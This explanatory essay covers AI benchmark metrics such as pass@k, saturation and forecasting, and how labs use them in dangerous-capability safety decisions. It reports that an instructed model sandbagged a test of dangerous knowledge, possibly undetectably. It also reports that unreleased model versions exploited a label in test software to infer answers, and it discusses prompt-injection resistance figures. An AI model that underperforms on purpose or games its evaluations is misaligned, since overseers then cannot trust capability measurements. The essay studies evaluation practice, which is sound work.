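The gap between pass@k and pass@1 is a natural estimate of how much training can gain. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, make this precise. They sort test problems into those the model gets right with its single default answer (G), those it misses but solves within K samples (S), and those it misses every time (U). The change in accuracy after training is exactly

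(share in S × fraction corrected) + (share in U × fraction corrected) − (share in G × fraction lost).

If S contains 25% of the problems, that term can add at most 25 points, and it adds 12.5 if training corrects half of them.

They tested this on two sets of multiple-choice logic questions with K = 8. They used a simpler training method than reinforcement learning, in which the model only imitated its own correct answers to problems in S. For Llama-3.1-8B, S contained about a quarter of the test problems, and accuracy rose by 12.3 and 15.3 points on the two sets. For Mistral-7B, S contained less than a tenth, and accuracy rose by 4.6 and 5.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, S contained about 2%, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points on both sets, indistinguishable from no change.

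The size of the gap therefore predicted which model would gain most. It was less useful for predicting where the gain would come from, because training also corrected some problems in U. On multiple-choice questions, a model can get a right answer by luck in eight samples, so part of Llama's large gap may have come from guessing.

Most of the benefit came from the problems that Llama solved on the first of its eight samples. Training on just those problems, with the rest of S replaced by problems Llama already got right, produced about 60% to 80% of the improvement that all of S gave over training only on problems it already got right. Problems that it solved only on its fifth to eighth sample added no measurable net gain when they replaced problems it already got right. Training on the correct answers to a mixture of failures, about half of which Llama had never solved, gave accuracy 9.5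 and 6.9 points lower than training on S alone.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined forecasts for individual problems, focusing on those that base models solve in at most 25 of 256 attempts. It found that separate training runs tend to improve the same problems, and that models that others have already trained are better predictors of these gains than measurements of the base model. For one base model, some of the gain came from learning to finish with a properly marked answer. A low success rate caused by unfinished answers is much easier to raise than one caused by missing knowledge, and pass@k alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

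### Fitting an S-curve to benchmark scores

Scores on a benchmark typically rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Forecasters often fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the best score over time,

score = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, r is the speed of the rise and m is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The early part of the curve contains almost no information about L. The two curves below have ceilings of 100% and 93%, and each step is half a year.

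| Half-years since the first test | Ceiling of 100% (r = 1, m = 4) | Ceiling of 93% (r = 1.04, m = 3.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 89.6% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 91.8% |

The curves differ by at most 0.2 points during the first two years. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the standard error at a score of 50% is 2.2 points, so real data could not distinguish the curves. Even at the fifth step, the gap is smaller than one standard error. Yet only one curve ever reaches 95%, after three and a half years.

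Equal gains in ability add fewer points near a ceiling, so both curves also slow sharply while ability keeps rising at a constant rate. Someone who plotted only the scores might conclude that AI progress had stalled.

A forecaster can correct for this by using the ratio of the points a model has scored to the points still available, but that requires knowing the ceiling. Suppose the best score rises from 88.1% to 92% in half a year. If the ceiling is 100%, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.44, less than half the steady pace, which would mean progress has slowed. If the ceiling is 93%, it rises by 1.63, more than 1.5 times the steady pace, which would mean progress has sped up.

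SWE-bench Verified shows how this can go wrong. A curve fitted in February 2026 to its slowing scores could easily have levelled off in the mid-80s, close to the 83.6% ceiling suggested by its faulty tasks. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach by the end of June 2022. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher who commissioned the forecasts, compared them with the results. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The median forecast was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

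Part of the surprise on MATH came from repeated attempts. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% by majority vote over many samples. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. Forecasters therefore need to specify how many attempts the model gets.

Other forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, expected agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.9% in August and passed 85% only between February and April 2026. The forecast was therefore eight to ten months early, although it missed by only about ten points.

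These cases show errors in both directions, and the size of an error depends on whether it is measured in points or months. They don't amount to a track record, because people tend to remember the forecasts that missed by the most.

### Trends in time horizons and capability indices

Time horizons and capability indices have no fixed ceiling, which makes their trends easier to extend. In its original study in March 2025, METR found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 10 hours by November 2026, but the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled about four times in 15 months, or about once every three and a half months.

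The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Errors in the human working times could lower the estimate to as little as 17 hours, but that would still be well above the forecast. The seven-month figure was an average over six years, and a straight line through such a long history adjusts slowly when the pace changes. Progress near the end of that period was already faster than the average.

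Epoch's index suggests steadier progress. It rose by 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or about 17 points a year. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had added another 16 points, a pace of at least 13 a year. This needn't conflict with the horizon measure, because the index can rise steadily while the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Three selected models are also too few to establish whether the pace changed by a few points a year.

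A modest speed-up takes time to detect. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, individual models land two points above or below the trend, and the pace then increases by a third, to 20 points a year. Six months later, new models will be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from one good release.

Google DeepMind faced this problem in October 2026, when it used an internal capability index to judge whether AI was speeding up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that the index had risen at a steady rate and that the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

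A steady index is reasonable evidence against a large, sustained acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI contributed, because it doesn't show how fast the company would have progressed without AI. If progress was becoming harder, help from AI might have kept the pace constant when it would otherwise have fallen. On the other hand, growth in computing power might have raised the pace without any help from AI. The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

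## Choosing a metric for safety decisions

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it has less than a 10% chance of completing a certain harmful task, and the model succeeds in 2% of test attempts. The chance of at least one success is 11% in six attempts and 87% (1 − 0.98^100) in 100. The model therefore passes if the limit applies to pass@1, but not if it applies to pass@100.

If a single success is enough to cause harm and failures have little consequence, the developer should look at pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts a determined user could make. If a project needs the model to succeed every time, pass^k or a metric with a high threshold, such as Cover@0.9, is more relevant. The model in this example would succeed three times in a row only 8 times in a million.

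Failed attempts may also be risky for the person making them. If each failure brings a 5% chance that the provider notices and closes the account, the chance of a success within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 29%.

The 87% applies to a single task. If 2% is the average success rate over a benchmark, pass@100 could be anywhere from 2% to 87%, depending on how much the rates differ between tasks, so evaluators have to measure pass@100 directly.

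In tests of safeguards, the attacker needs only one success, so the defence has to hold every time. Some tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) count the model as successful against n attacks only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Small gains near the ceiling matter a great deal by this standard. OpenAI also measured resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and documents to redirect an AI agent, which rose from an average of 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same chance of working, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from 2% to 81%.

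### How many attempts developers use

For models released in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published dangerous-capability results based on anything from one attempt per task to 30.

| Test | Developer and model | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts |
| Long virology tasks | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Best score in 5 attempts |
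| Software tasks of more than an hour | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Average over 10 attempts |
| Finding flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Pass@1, estimated from 3 attempts |
| Predicting which proteins bind | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Pass@4 |
| Exploiting known flaws in browser software (ExploitBench) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Every stage reached in any of 5 attempts |
| Reverse-engineering programs (SRE-Bench) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Pass@1 and pass@4 |

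OpenAI's experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench fairly easy to find, so the company chose pass@1 to measure how consistently the model finds them. A consistent model costs less per flaw and makes fewer of the repeated attempts that monitoring systems look for.

Anthropic says rare successes in hacking tests matter because even a moderate success rate could help an attacker when failed attempts have little consequence. It adds that a high score over many attempts may be of little use to novices, who need the model to do everything alone, but could still help experts.

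The threshold for the software tasks was reliable performance on a majority, so Anthropic used the average number of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 of 45, just under the limit of 22.5. Counting every task it solved at least once would almost certainly have put it over the limit. That count would have stayed under only if the model had solved exactly 22 tasks at least once, with an average success rate of 97% on those tasks.

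Using pass@4 is harder to justify for the protein test. OpenAI set a threshold of 30%, reasoning that errors compound over a long project, so a step with a low success rate can hold back the whole project. That argument is about reliability, but pass@4 gives full credit for one success in four attempts. If every problem had the same success rate, 8.5% per attempt would be enough to reach the threshold. The lenient metric at least errs on the side of caution, since the test was meant to rule a capability out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.6%.

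Even 30 attempts may be far fewer than a determined attacker would make. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has only a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, and 30 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 10%.

Reporting both coverage and average success helps with more than one kind of decision. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that the model solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six and averaged 27%. Counting only the tasks each model solved at least once, the success rates were about 66% and 45%, so GPT-6 Astra was both more able and more consistent.

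### When a low score rules a capability out

Many dangerous-capability tests can show that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has the ability. For example, Anthropic has a set of small AI research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. A higher score only calls for a closer look. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so the test did not rule out that ability.

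A low score rules out an ability only if the test drew out what the model can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools and time they give a model. Poor elicitation can hide an ability however many attempts the model gets. For example, if a task requires a tool that the model doesn't have, the model's pass@k is zero for every k.

Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can have a large effect, as one of Anthropic's tests shows. The model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take a skilled person about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each test in this group, but Opus 4.6's best result with the company's standard scaffold was a 190-fold speed-up, short of the 8-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold, the same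 model reached 427-fold, past the 40-hour mark.

Refusals can hide ability too. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge (63.33%), below the 80% threshold. It refused 16 others, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score was 90%. The model's true ability is probably between these scores, because it would have got some of the 16 wrong. It would have needed to get 10 of them right to reach the threshold. To reduce this problem, Anthropic runs some tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, although even those versions sometimes refuse.

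A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The experiment does not show whether the model sandbags without being told to. Extra attempts would do little to reveal sandbagging, since a sandbagging model can fail on every attempt.

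For reasons like these, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic tests several versions of a model saved during training and, for many of its dangerous-capability tests, reports the highest score among them. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high, but overestimating is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability.

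### What a saturated test leaves open

Once a model scores near a test's ceiling, the test can no longer rule out the capability. It also can't prove that the model has the capability, because test tasks are usually easier than real-world ones. It can't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, either.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that in 2026, many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the two models look more alike than they were. The version of Mythos Preview released to selected organisations was much better at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Some of the confusion also arose because some published scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

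GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The company thinks contamination may have inflated the result, because the benchmark uses old flaws that the model could have read about. When OpenAI built a similar test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores reach the maximum sooner when k is large. A model with a 20% success rate on every task has a pass@30 of 99.9%. Of the tasks Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every one at least once in 30 attempts, so later models can't score higher on pass@30. Pass@1 still had a little room to rise, at 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. An evaluator who needs pass@30 for the safety decision can still use pass@1 from the same runs to track progress.

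### What developers relied on instead

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests, most of its automated tests of AI research and most of its harder biology tests. The company repeated a warning from its previous system card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", and it turned to evidence from people.

In biology, the main evidence was expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and trials that measured how much the model helped people. In one trial, experts with access to Opus 4.6 wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been unable to rule out the capability if the average had been below 1.8. In earlier rounds it had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but it changed the limit after consulting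 experts. The result was on the safe side of both limits, but it is less useful for tracking progress because experts with the previous model, who averaged 5.6 errors, had four days instead of three.

For AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether better software could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic then contacted those five, and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

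METR, an outside evaluator, found this evidence inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have believed the chance was 40% and still have counted as saying no. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could also have biased the result. One of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. METR added that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone.

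METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own measurements of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a whole field. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave two different reasons for ruling out this risk. It had not seen AI double the pace of its own progress for a sustained period, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. These measures have no ceiling and are closer to the outcome of concern. But a change of pace takes time to detect, so the first measure could come too late to be a warning. METR had recommended adding earlier signals, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI research.

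A developer can also act without settling the question. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It assumes the model could and applies the corresponding protections.

OpenAI replaced its saturated hacking tests with attempts on real software. It had assembled 63 challenges for GPT-5.6 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. To rule out "Critical" ability, the highest level in its safety framework, OpenAI gave Sol a large amount of computing power and had it try to exploit widely used, well-protected programs. Sol produced no working critical-severity exploit against the standard versions of these programs.

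When a test is the dangerous task itself, one success is enough to show that the capability exists. GPT-6 Astra broke the protections of a browser's standard release after a total of 41 hours of work, supervised by experts who were not allowed to offer ideas. OpenAI classified the model as Critical. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two groups may have defined "hardened" differently, but the model's failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel its success against the browser.

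### Are public tests being used up?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that AI progress makes the tests that governments need to regulate it less useful. They point out that the European Union's AI Act and the United Kingdom's AI safety institute both depend partly on valid benchmark results. If those benchmarks are saturated or contaminated, a regulator may approve a model based on a score that is a poor measure of its risks.

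They express the argument as a model. The usefulness of a test item is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best AI models and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have optimised for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A benchmark's validity, B, is the weighted sum over its items, and the random error in a score has a variance proportional to 1/B². If half of a benchmark's validity disappears, that variance quadruples.

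As c rises, only the hardest items still separate the best models. Esposito and Zhang argue that very few experts can write such items, so replacements cost more and more. Private organisations invest too little because most of the benefit goes to others, and companies have a motive to steer benchmarks towards their own strengths. The proposed remedy is public funding for independent testing bodies that keep live questions secret but publish how they write, check and retire them.

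The model's definitions guarantee the loss of validity, so evidence for it has to come from outside the model. Recent hacking tests fit the pattern well. OpenAI chose its 63 challenges because a strong AI model rarely solved them, and retired the set as saturated when it released GPT-6 Astra.

The claim about rising costs has weaker support. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work. The premium over main-job pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people on the hardest quarter of tasks than for people on the easiest quarter. This shows that harder work pays more, but the data don't measure the cost of writing benchmark items or show that this cost accelerates as models improve.

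Some difficult tests also don't depend on experts inventing questions. Tests can be built from newly disclosed software flaws, which keep appearing, and OpenAI's new biology tests take their answers from unpublished laboratory measurements. Experts are still needed to interpret the scores. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside specialists to help set thresholds for three of the biology tests, and calls the thresholds preliminary.

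Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because it keeps z low but does not affect c. Anthropic's internal research tasks were not public benchmarks, yet Opus 4.6 saturated most of them. Private tests can also fail in ways that outsiders would struggle to discover. In the protein test, each problem had five candidates, and the model was not supposed to know that only one was correct. OpenAI found that some unreleased versions of its model had worked this out from a label in the test software. With that knowledge, a model could reach a pass@4 of 59% by picking one candidate at random each time, almost twice the danger threshold.

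A test that no longer separates the best models may still work for weaker ones. OpenAI cited two smaller GPT-5.6 models' lower scores on its hacking challenges as part of its argument that they were no more dangerous than Sol. A regulator could likewise keep an old benchmark to screen models well behind the leaders, since a low score would still be evidence of limited ability.

The concern about control is better supported. As public tests become less useful, companies supply more of the evidence through staff surveys, internal trials and confidential tests. METR could examine Anthropic's survey only under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it removed nothing. Esposito and Zhang want companies that rely on benchmarks for regulatory approval to disclose each test's difficulty, age, saturation and checks for contamination. Their list leaves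 out the number of attempts and the tools the model had, either of which can change the conclusion.
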